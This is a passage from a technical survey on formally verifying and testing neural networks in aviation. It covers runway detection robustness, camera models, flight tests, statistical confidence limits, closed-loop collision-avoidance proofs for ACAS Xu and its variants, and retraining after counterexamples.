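| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Noise is much harder to check than a brightness change because it has 12,544 unknowns, one for each pixel. A brightness change has only one unknown, the amount added, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

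On the pixel scale assumed earlier, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 shades, so the 16 proofs at that level cover visibly different pictures, and the four violations are a concern. The noise proofs cover only changes far smaller than one shade. The network did better when the noise was confined to small patches around the key points. It passed on every image with patches of size 2 and changes of up to 0.01, or two to three shades, but on none with patches of size 64.

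One pixel in the shrunken image covers about 36 in the original, which was 4,000 pixels wide, so the one-pixel limit is less strict than it may sound. As with any local stability property, a network that misplaced a corner in the same way every time would also pass. A uniform change in brightness also does not represent a cloud's shadow across half the runway or the glare of a low sun. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses geometric changes to the image, which are another gap.

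### Proofs about the runway box

The usual measure of how accurately a network has drawn the box around a runway is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that the predicted and true boxes share ÷ total area that they cover

If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, together they cover an area of 14, so the IoU is 1/14. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

Solvers are built for linear properties, but IoU is not linear. So in *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) first used a standard method such as CROWN to calculate a range for each of the box's four coordinates. They then used a separate calculation to find the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

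For the second step, the researchers, from Airbus and ONERA, used the fact that IoU always rises as a coordinate moves towards its true value. The box with the lowest IoU must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, so only 16 boxes need to be compared. The more obvious method, dividing the smallest possible shared area by the largest possible total area, gives a needlessly low answer because there may be no single box that produces both extremes.

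They tested a small network on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, from about 600 to 2,000 metres away in clear weather. The property required an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Change | Proved with the obvious method | Proved with the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 78% | 94% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11% | 67% |
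| Contrast up to 0.01 | 69% | 83% |
| Contrast up to 0.03 | 13% | 38% |

Both columns describe the same network, so an engineer using the obvious method might have retrained it for no reason. The exact method still proved only two-thirds of the cases for a brightness change of about two shades. The boxes were least stable when the aircraft was far away. Cohen and colleagues do not specify how far from the runway a detector should be stable or what IoU it should reach, and a safety requirement would need both numbers.

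An IoU of 0.5 is also a doubtful target. A predicted box that covers exactly the left 60% of the true box has an IoU of 0.6, so it passes, but it cuts off the runway's right-hand corners. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), position estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the share of the true box that the predicted box covers. Daedalean's system expands each box to three times its size before cropping, to leave a margin.

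Cohen and colleagues also suggest combining their result with the key-point proofs to cover both stages of a landing system, using the smaller of the two noise tolerances, 0.00000001. They call this combination naive, and it leaves a gap because the key-point proofs do not cover shifted pictures. When noise moves the box, the crop moves too, so the second network receives a picture that is shifted as well as noisy. Also, if each stage passes on 90% of images, as few as 80% may pass both.

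### Writing the camera as a network

A proof about small changes to an image applies only near the chosen images. To cover every view from a range of positions, the solver needs a formula that turns a position into an image. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built such a formula out of ReLUs for a very simple camera, so they could join it to the landing network.

Their runway consists of two lines, its left and right edges. Each pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise. To test for a crossing, the formula checks whether the runway line intersects any of the pixel's four sides, which comes down to comparing the signs of a few numbers. ReLUs can do this exactly, with the help of identities such as:

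|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The network needs no training because geometry fixes all its weights. The only obstacle is that a camera divides by distance, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, so that the division happens before the network runs.

The joined network maps a position to a steering command, and a solver can check it over a whole region of positions. The study divided the space into 4,096 regions for a closed-loop check of a simulated landing. With images of 16 by 16 pixels, the solver PeregriNN averaged 76 seconds per region, so checking all of them would take about 86 hours. The study reports times for 100 random regions and for the first 500.

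The camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, or about 17,000 per line for a 16-by-16 image and 71 million for a 1,024-by-1,024 image. It also leaves out noise and shows only two runway lines. The proof holds for every image the model can produce, but a real camera would also show grass, taxiways, tyre marks and shadows. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies geometric models to the position estimate itself.

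### Training a network to imitate the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce the images instead. They used the same simulated Cessna, airport and 8-by-16 image format as the runway alignment network described earlier. Their generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance, its heading, and two "latent" numbers that account for everything else, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They trained it on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, in competition with a second network that learned to tell real images from generated ones.

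Joining the generator to the steering network gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver found the range of steering commands over all the images the generator could produce. They then used those ranges to check the closed loop.

The guarantee covers only generated images, so Katz and colleagues measured how well these represent the training images. For each training image, a solver found the most similar image that the generator could make. This showed that an alternative generator mostly produced views between the centreline dashes, so a proof that used it would have left out much of the runway.

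The measure also has limits. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 22 shades each. To extend the proof to the real images, an engineer would have to show that the steering network tolerates any difference of that size. The comparison also uses the generator's training images, so it cannot be used to detect conditions missing from them, such as other runways, rain or darkness. The researchers also had to exclude the outer part of the latent range because the generator produced flawed images there.

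*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original camera images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. Each image therefore contained 216,000 numbers, which Katz and colleagues reduced to 128 to keep the check manageable. They also replaced their first generator, which imitated the simulator, with a smaller one that imitated the first generator, so the proof depends on two successive approximations.

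Later work adds statistics to account for the generator's imperfections. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine a generator with statistical limits that do not assume a particular probability distribution. They tested the method on landings in X-Plane 11, among other tasks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also adds randomness to the model that stands in for the camera.

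### The Daedalean and FAA flight tests

Flight tests avoid the modelling problem because the camera sees real runways. On 31 March 2021, Daedalean flew its system in Florida on a Cessna 182 with FAA observers. Balduzzi and colleagues report 18 approaches over two flights. They designed the system for use in daylight, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, but some tests deliberately went beyond its limits.

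The system performed well on a runway from the training data. On the first approach, it stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. On an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, it worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It rated its estimates as highly uncertain and gave no guidance. It did better on another unfamiliar runway at the same airport, despite severe sun glare.

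Other failures were harder to foresee. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway with a marked line at each end. In the evening, the FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. During sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could search the full image only once every 1.4 seconds.

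None of the proofs above would have found the river, since each starts from images or models of a runway. An engineer who knows about the river can add similar images to the training and test data. The flights were less useful for measuring accuracy, because the GPS positions used for comparison were uncertain by about 10 metres. The part of the system that rejects unfamiliar images was unfinished, and Daedalean had switched it off.

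### What a finite number of landings can show

If n independent landings all succeed, the true failure rate p could still be fairly high. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that satisfies:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

After n perfect approaches, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. For 18 perfect approaches, the exact bound would be 15%, and the Daedalean approaches were not all perfect.

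In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) set a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches for a runway detector. Showing through flights that a detector meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Two of the three worked at Xwing, whose cargo airline made about 400 flights a week. At that rate, the flights would have taken 75 weeks, or 144 years for a limit of one failure in a million.

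If the sample is counted in images instead of landings, a camera can collect a million quickly. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that this takes 46 hours of flight at six images per second, plus six weeks for 20 people to label the images. They measure the network's error in units of the uncertainty that the network itself predicts. With a million images, they calculate, the true average error would lie within about 0.03 of the measured average, with a chance of less than one in ten million that this is wrong.

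That calculation treats the images as independent, but consecutive images look almost the same. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors typically persist for about three seconds, or 18 images. A million images would then count as only about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 0.03 to about 0.12. The million images were also hypothetical, and the team took its error figures from a smaller dataset. They left out one runway where the errors were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data, although a safety case would need to give that runway the most attention.

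Correlation matters even more for rare failures. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 10% of images, and the system loses track after ten misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues put the chance of losing track during five minutes of flight at about one in six million if the misses are independent. But if misses come in three-second runs, like the errors of their other network, every run is long enough to lose track, and five minutes would contain about ten such runs.

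Images from one approach share the same runway, sunlight and camera, so together they may amount to little more than one observation. Durand and colleagues therefore keep all the images from a landing together, either in the training data or in the test data. Their test set has 3,488 images but only nine flights. If each flight counted as one success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 28%.

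Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can give a weaker guarantee with less data. Suppose an engineer has 999 test images and records how much each predicted box must grow to enclose the runway. Growing every future box by the 990th smallest of those amounts gives at least a 99% chance of enclosing the runway in a new image. This again assumes that the new image comes from the same conditions as the test images and that the order of the images doesn't matter. Video from a few approaches doesn't meet these assumptions. A 99.99% guarantee would need at least 9,999 test images.

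### Searching a simulator for failures

Durand and colleagues argue that formal solvers are too slow for the large networks that companies use. They accept that pixel noise can imitate realistic sensor errors, but say it does not capture changes in properties such as brightness or scale. Their method varies the conditions of the approach, which in their example are the descent angle and the distance to the runway, each with an assumed probability distribution. An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation runs the detector at a few points, estimates the boundary between success and failure, and chooses the most informative points to test next. Finally, it adds up the probability of all the conditions in the failure region.

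The researchers stopped early, after 33 rounds, for the sake of the example. The estimated failure probability was then 0.0058, 58 times the limit of 0.0001. They suggest that the developers could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, improve the network, or check the predicted boundary with real flights. The researchers would describe the failures only in general terms and keep the failed images secret, to prevent the developers from fitting the network to the test.

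This method works with a network of any size and estimates the quantity that the requirement limits, but it guarantees nothing between the sampled points. The estimate would miss a small failure region that none of the 33 rounds came near, perhaps at one particular sun angle. The units also differ, because the requirement is per approach and the calculation picks one random distance at a time. An aircraft passes through every distance on its way down, so a failure region that covers 1% of the distances could affect every approach.

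### Runway datasets

All these methods need images with known runway positions, and few real ones are public. Bougacha and colleagues made LARD 2.0, a dataset of about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 airports. They rendered the same aircraft positions with five tools, including Google Earth and two flight simulators, so that a network would not learn the quirks of any single tool. Runway positions differ between the tools, sometimes by several metres. At 280 metres from the runway, a three-metre difference spans nearly ten pixels, so the team had to calibrate the runway corners separately for each tool.

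The dataset's 110,000 images show at most about 30,000 different views, because it has about 980 runways with 30 planned positions each. This makes it smaller for statistical purposes than the image count. The positions are also spread evenly over the permitted ranges instead of following real traffic, so the share of images on which a network fails is not its failure rate in service.

About half of the airports are reserved for testing, and none of their runways appear in the training data. Durand and colleagues instead trained on every runway their aircraft were expected to use. Testing at new airports shows how well a network works on unfamiliar runways. New flights to known runways only show how well it works on a different day, so a developer with only that evidence would have to restrict the system to a list of approved runways.

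The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new version includes airports with several runways, which matters for failures like the one at Vero Beach. It also marks whether each runway in an image is inside the operational design domain, just outside it or further away, which addresses a problem with the earlier data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared the original training images with a written domain for landing and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 (64%) were inside it. Images from outside the domain may still help a network learn, but a developer cannot count them as evidence that the data cover the domain.

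Valentin and colleagues examine the features that a runway network computes between its input and its output. They acknowledge that large networks still can't be fully explained, so examining these features can supplement tests on new images but not replace them.

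## Checking the network together with the aircraft's motion

A series of outputs can end in a collision even if each one satisfies every single-step property, because each output changes the network's next input. Suppose an intruder is 20 seconds away and approaching at the aircraft's own altitude. Either a climb or a descent would avoid it, so a reasonable property would allow both. A network that switched between the two every second could satisfy that property for most of the encounter, but the aircraft would still be near its original altitude when the intruder arrived.

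Checking the ten original ACAS Xu properties would not reveal failures that build up over several decisions, because each property covers a single decision. An engineer has to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together to find them.

### One step of a reachability analysis

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. An engineer calculates it one time step at a time.

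Suppose an intruder is 80 to 120 feet above the aircraft and still some distance away horizontally. The vertical separation is changing at a rate between −5 and 5 feet per second, where a negative rate means that the gap is closing. If neither aircraft accelerates, the separation one second later is the old separation plus the rate:

lowest: 80 − 5 = 75 feet

highest: 120 + 5 = 125 feet

Next, a solver works out which advisories the network can give in this new set. Suppose it finds that the network advises "descend" below 100 feet and "clear of conflict" above. The engineer splits the set at 100 feet and moves each part separately. In this invented example, a descent changes the rate by 8 feet per second over the next second, which adds 4 feet to the separation:

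| | "Descend" | "Clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Separation at the split | 75 to 100 ft | 100 to 125 ft |
| Rate at the split | −5 to 5 ft/s | −5 to 5 ft/s |
| Separation one second later | 74 to 109 ft | 95 to 130 ft |
| Rate one second later | 3 to 13 ft/s | −5 to 5 ft/s |

The number of parts could double every second, so many methods merge them again. The smallest box that holds both parts has separations of 74 to 130 feet and rates of −5 to 13 feet per second. It includes an intruder 74 feet away and closing at 5 feet per second, a state that neither part contains. The merged set is therefore larger than the true reachable set. If it contains no collision, the real system is safe, but any collision it does contain may be a false alarm caused by the merging.

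Even the first step added impossible states. A separation of 75 feet can only come from 80 feet with a rate of −5, but the box from 75 to 125 feet allows any rate at 75. An engineer can rule out such combinations by requiring the new separation minus the rate, which equals the old separation, to lie between 80 and 120. Julian and Kochenderfer use a similar constraint to analyze VerticalCAS.

The same steps would work for ice protection, with the heat balance of the wing in place of the equations of motion.

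### Safe regions for VerticalCAS

Julian and colleagues designed the safe regions described earlier so that verification would not require tracking the aircraft over time. They counted an advisory as safe if the aircraft could follow it for one second, then switch to the strongest climb or descent available and still avoid the intruder. If a network always gave a safe advisory when one existed, an encounter that began safely would stay safe. A solver could then check individual decisions and still show that the aircraft would avoid a collision.

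The check took 11 hours and 42,032 queries, of which 3,957 produced a counterexample. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network output "clear of conflict". In some of these a collision was seconds away, so the network had a real defect.

Other counterexamples arose because the requirement was too strict. In some encounters, "climb" stops being safe at exactly the point where "descend" becomes safe, and no other advisory is safe there. The network would have to switch from "climb" to "descend" at that exact point to pass, but a trained network will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only the states where at least two advisories are safe, which would give the network some room to switch.

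### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer then calculated reachable sets for smaller VerticalCAS networks. They divided the states into 653,600 cells, with the smallest cells where the two aircraft were close in altitude. For each cell, the solver ReluVal found every advisory that a network could give anywhere inside it. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time, because each query covered a small region.

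The analysis starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with every cell marked as reachable. It moves each cell forward one second under each possible advisory and marks every cell the result touches. At every step, it also marks the cells at the greatest altitude differences, since an intruder can appear from above or below at any time.

The aircraft may stay close horizontally after the 40 seconds, for example if they fly side by side. The analysis therefore continues until the set of marked cells stops changing. Each further second would then give the same set, so the proof covers all later time. For VerticalCAS, the set stopped changing after another 29 seconds, and no near collision was reachable.

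That proof assumed an intruder in level flight and a pilot who responded immediately with a fixed acceleration. For an ordinary climb or descent, the acceleration was 12.2 feet per second squared. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the pilot's acceleration vary:

| Permitted variation in acceleration | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft meet | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 ft | Yes |
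| ±2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| ±4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| ±5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| ±6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

The limit for a near collision is 100 feet, so the proof at ±5 has a margin of one foot. Merging could have caused the failure at ±6, so that failure does not show that the network is unsafe.

With a three-second pilot delay, many near collisions became reachable. If the intruder was slightly above, the network advised a descent. But a pilot still following an older advisory might climb past the intruder, and the network would then reverse its advice. This could happen repeatedly, as with the alternating network at the start of this section. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocked a second reversal, they could prove the system safe with the same delay. They did not have to retrain the network, because the rule sits outside it.

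HorizontalCAS was harder to analyze because turning makes the equations of motion nonlinear. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and it covered only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. With exact turns and an intruder flying straight, the two aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The analysis checks their positions only once a second, but at these speeds they can close by at most 385 feet in that time, so they cannot come within 500 feet of each other between checks.

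When the researchers allowed even slightly inexact turns, the proof failed. They recomputed the table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. The new networks stayed safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but alerted more often.

### A proof for small uncrewed aircraft

A network can be safe in the closed loop even if it fails some single-step checks. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied networks trained on a prototype of ACAS sXu, a version for small drones. They first checked whether each network gave the expected advisory throughout regions where the advisory in the prototype's table stays the same. For the median network, 99.7% of the sampled volume passed, but for the worst only 67% did.

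They then checked the closed loop at one pair of speeds. With a grid of 6.9 million cells, the check was inconclusive because the cells were too large. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart. Under the proof's assumptions, the disagreements with the table did not lead to a near collision.

Irfan and colleagues also ran the original table through the same analysis:

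| Permitted variation in turn rate | Separation proved for the networks | Separation proved for the table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| ±0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| ±0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft |

The networks did better in every row, although they only approximate the table. But these figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true separations may be larger. The analysis may have been less precise for the table, so the comparison doesn't prove that the networks are safer. An engineer should still run the table through the same analysis, because if neither the table nor the network passes, retraining the network to match the table more closely may not help.

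### ACAS Xu: ten proofs, then collisions

The ACAS Xu networks used in most solver research are larger and cover a wide range of speeds. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues wrote ten closed-loop properties for the five of the 45 networks that handle two aircraft at the same altitude. Each property describes an encounter on a collision course, such as an intruder overtaking from behind or approaching head-on. The aircraft's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or backwards.

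Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten properties. They represent the reachable states with star sets, shapes defined by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far the shape extends. A star set can preserve the relationship between position and heading, which a box loses. The tools also record which advisory produced each set. In an example with two possible advisories at every step, this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

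nnenum needed about three minutes per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. An earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, had used NNV with starting positions that varied by only 100 feet.

In two of the ten encounters, the tools predicted different flight paths. When the researchers simulated an intruder overtaking the aircraft, the tools' predictions of the aircraft's sideways position differed by up to about 1,100 feet. A tiny difference in calculation may have changed one advisory, causing the paths to diverge. Both paths were safe, but an engineer would need to find out which tool, if either, matches the software on the aircraft.

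The ten encounters cover very little of what the system has to handle. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety over the full range of speeds and directions and found collisions instead, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that only flew straight.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions, dividing all the possible ones into about 1.3 million small sets. For each set and advisory, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given that advisory there. If no earlier state fits, the near collision cannot happen. If a chain of earlier states leads back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, it is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

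To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. They then replayed each path on the original networks without rounding, and some of the collisions still happened. The search usually found one in less than a minute.

In one of these collisions, a fast intruder came up from behind. The aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into it. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network received a completely different number even though the aircraft had barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

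Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one near collision in every 21 million encounters.

They did complete a proof for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is almost entirely above the 600-knot limit of the collision avoidance standards. The proof also applies only if the aircraft's software rounds the inputs the same way. The proof checks for collisions once a second, but two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

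### Why some studies find the networks safe and others do not

The studies used different networks and made different assumptions:

| System and study | Speeds, own aircraft and intruder | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer | Own climb or descent rate up to 2,500 ft/min | Level intruder, immediate response | Proved safe |
| VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer | As above | Three-second pilot delay | Proved safe only with a block on second reversals |
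| HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer | 200 and 185 ft/s | Straight intruder, exact turns | Proved safe |
| ACAS sXu prototype, Irfan and colleagues | 186 and 142 ft/s | Turn rates within 0.1°/s | Proved safe |
| ACAS Xu, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | One pair per encounter | Straight intruder, same altitude | Ten encounters proved safe |
| ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran | 100 to 1,200 and 0 to 1,200 ft/s | Straight intruder, exact turns | Collisions found |
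| ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran | 200 and 185 ft/s | As above, with rounded inputs | Proved safe |

The last two rows explain most of the disagreement. Bak and Tran tested the same ACAS Xu networks at the speeds used in the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, and the networks passed in about a minute. At these speeds, the aircraft can outrun the intruder. The networks failed when the speeds could vary, mostly when the intruder was much faster than the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They point out that their method cannot guarantee safety if the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the aircraft, because the intruder could chase the aircraft into a collision.

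Near collisions are much more common when the intruder turns. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million random encounters at the same altitude. The near-collision rate was 0.0008% when the intruder flew straight, and between 0.04% and 0.06% when it turned constantly. They judged that the tools of 2023 could not produce a proof over the full range of conditions, even for an intruder flying straight.

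Julian and Kochenderfer accounted for sensor error of up to 5% in the intruder's position by enlarging every cell before running the solver. The solver then took about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis had to assume that the network might keep switching between them. They suggest a larger penalty for reversals or a rule against repeated ones.

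None of the proofs in the table combines a slow pilot, a turning intruder and sensor error, although a real encounter could easily involve all three. To use one of these proofs, an engineer would have to show that the aircraft will fly only within the proof's assumptions or repeat the analysis with weaker assumptions.

### Proofs with no time limit

Reachable sets can give a guarantee for all time only if they stop growing. An engineer can instead prove that a simple rule is safe forever and then show that the network's outputs always satisfy the rule.

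An aircraft taxiing towards a stop line shows how this works. Let d be its distance from the line in metres and v its speed in metres per second. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it can stop in time whenever:

v² ≤ 4d

At 40 metres and 10 metres per second, this holds because 100 is less than 160. If the aircraft coasts for one second, it will be 30 metres from the line, and the condition still holds because 100 is less than 120. If it accelerates by 2 metres per second squared for that second, it will be 29 metres away at 12 metres per second. It can then no longer stop in time, because 144 is more than 116. The rule therefore permits coasting but forbids that acceleration. Full braking is always permitted, so the aircraft never runs out of safe choices.

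If a is the acceleration that the network chooses for the next second, the property to check is:

if v² ≤ 4d, then (v + a)² ≤ 4(d − v − a/2)

This covers a single decision, but if it holds for every state, the aircraft will never cross the line, however long it taxis. The original ACAS Xu properties have no such link to a rule already known to be safe.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this idea into a general method. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. An engineer first uses it to prove that a rule is safe, or takes a proven rule from earlier research. Software then converts the rule into a property of the network, and a solver checks whether the network has that property.

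These properties often contain squares and products, as in the taxiing example, but most solvers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that starts with linear approximations and switches to exact calculations where it finds possible counterexamples. On a vertical collision avoidance benchmark, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. For the unsafe scenarios, they listed every region where the network broke the rule.

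A network that breaks the rule may still be safe, because the rule can forbid safe actions. The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the rule. If the taxiway is icy and the aircraft can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the proof above no longer applies.

A related kind of proof uses a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and can never change from zero or negative to positive as the system runs. In the taxiing example, v² − 4d would work. When nobody can write such a function by hand, researchers have trained networks to find one, but they then have to verify it. Teuber and colleagues report that for continuous motion, this verification had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers.

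### Taxiing and landing by camera

The equations of motion can be simpler for a camera-guided aircraft than for collision avoidance, because a runway does not move, but the network's inputs are harder to predict. In collision avoidance, each state gives the network one set of inputs if the sensors are perfect, whereas a camera at one position on a runway can produce many different images, each of which may lead to a different steering command.

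In the taxiing study from the previous section, Katz and colleagues combined the steering commands for each cell with the equations of motion to find where the aircraft could go next. The aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centreline, with its nose within 10 degrees of the runway direction, and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

The aircraft in that study taxis at 5 metres per second. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. Just after touchdown, at 60 metres per second, the same error would make it drift at more than 10 metres per second. A proof at taxiing speed therefore provides no evidence about the runway alignment system described earlier, even if the network and the images are identical.

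The model in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, ties the variation between images to physical conditions such as lighting. An engineer can then say which conditions a proof covers, which is difficult when the variation comes from random numbers with no physical meaning. On the taxiing images, the new model's typical pixel error was about a fifth lower than that of a Katz generator of the same size. The model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) produces only one image for each state, which makes the analysis easier but leaves out the variation found in real camera images.

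The new closed-loop proofs in the 2026 paper are for a car that has to brake before an obstacle. An earlier method had left 38% of the starting states undecided. The researchers settled all of them, proving 6,536 of 10,000 cells safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. They settled more than half of the safe cells by working backwards from the crash, as Bak and Tran did. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, for greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. With colour images and a new image model, they had settled about 82% of the cells after 550 hours.

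Their analysis lets the lighting change freely from one step to the next. This assumption is pessimistic because sunlight rarely changes 20 times a second, but it lets the proof cover both a brief flash of glare and glare that lasts the whole approach. The proof still applies only to images the model can produce. The researchers trained and tested the model on simulated images, and there is no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

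The taxiing model also leaves out wind and error in the steering. That would be a serious omission for a landing, because the rules require manufacturers to vary the wind and turbulence in their simulations. An engineer could include gusts by enlarging the reachable set at every step by the furthest a gust could push the aircraft. The set would then grow faster, so the proof would be more likely to fail even for a good network.

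## Retraining after a failed check, and checking again

Retraining is the right response to a counterexample only if the fault lies in the training data or the network. If the property is wrong, retraining will teach the network the wrong behaviour. A counterexample outside the operational design domain needs no retraining.

### Finding the fault

An engineer can check the possible faults in this order:

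| Fault | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The source table or simulation also violates it | Rewrite the property |
| Input region | The counterexample cannot occur in the operational design domain | Redraw the region |
| Data | There are few examples near the counterexample, or their labels are wrong | Correct or add data, then retrain |
| Network | The nearby data are correct but the network's output is not | Retrain, repair or enlarge the network |

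In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, Muraro retrained 40 HorizontalCAS networks to satisfy eight properties, but some of the properties themselves needed checking. Two of them require a strong turn away from a nearby intruder in states where the lookup table gives different advice. Retraining still made all 16 affected networks pass, after about 45 rounds on average. If the table is the specification, those networks now give wrong advice in the states the properties cover. One of the two also has a misprint, in that its description says "strong right" but its formula says "strong left", and a solver would check whichever version the engineer entered. Another two properties cover intruders up to 60,760 feet away, although the networks' range ends at 56,000 feet.

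The Airbus network that predicts structural stresses is a harder case, because longer training did not make it more stable. Ducoffe and colleagues found 442 unstable points out of 1,000 after two passes through the training data and 448 after 500 passes. Most violations were of the 5% limit on changes in larger stresses, and they suggest looking into a looser limit. Even a network that matched the simulation exactly can break the current one. An engineer could run the original simulation on some of the counterexamples. If the simulated stress also changes by more than 5%, the limit is too strict.

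### Boeing's taxiing network

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) carried out a full round of diagnosis and retraining on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varies the time of day, weather and starting position, and runs each case in a flight simulator. It can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

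Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It passed in 55% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9%.

The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the fault was in the network rather than the steering software. The network did badly in the early morning, and its estimates led the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a crossing runway hides the painted lines. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

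They trained new networks on sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original training set:

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did best overall but worse than the other two new networks along the rest of the runway. Because the training set had a fixed size, the extra images replaced ordinary ones, and the share of images from 400 to 1,200 metres along the runway fell from 40% to 10%.

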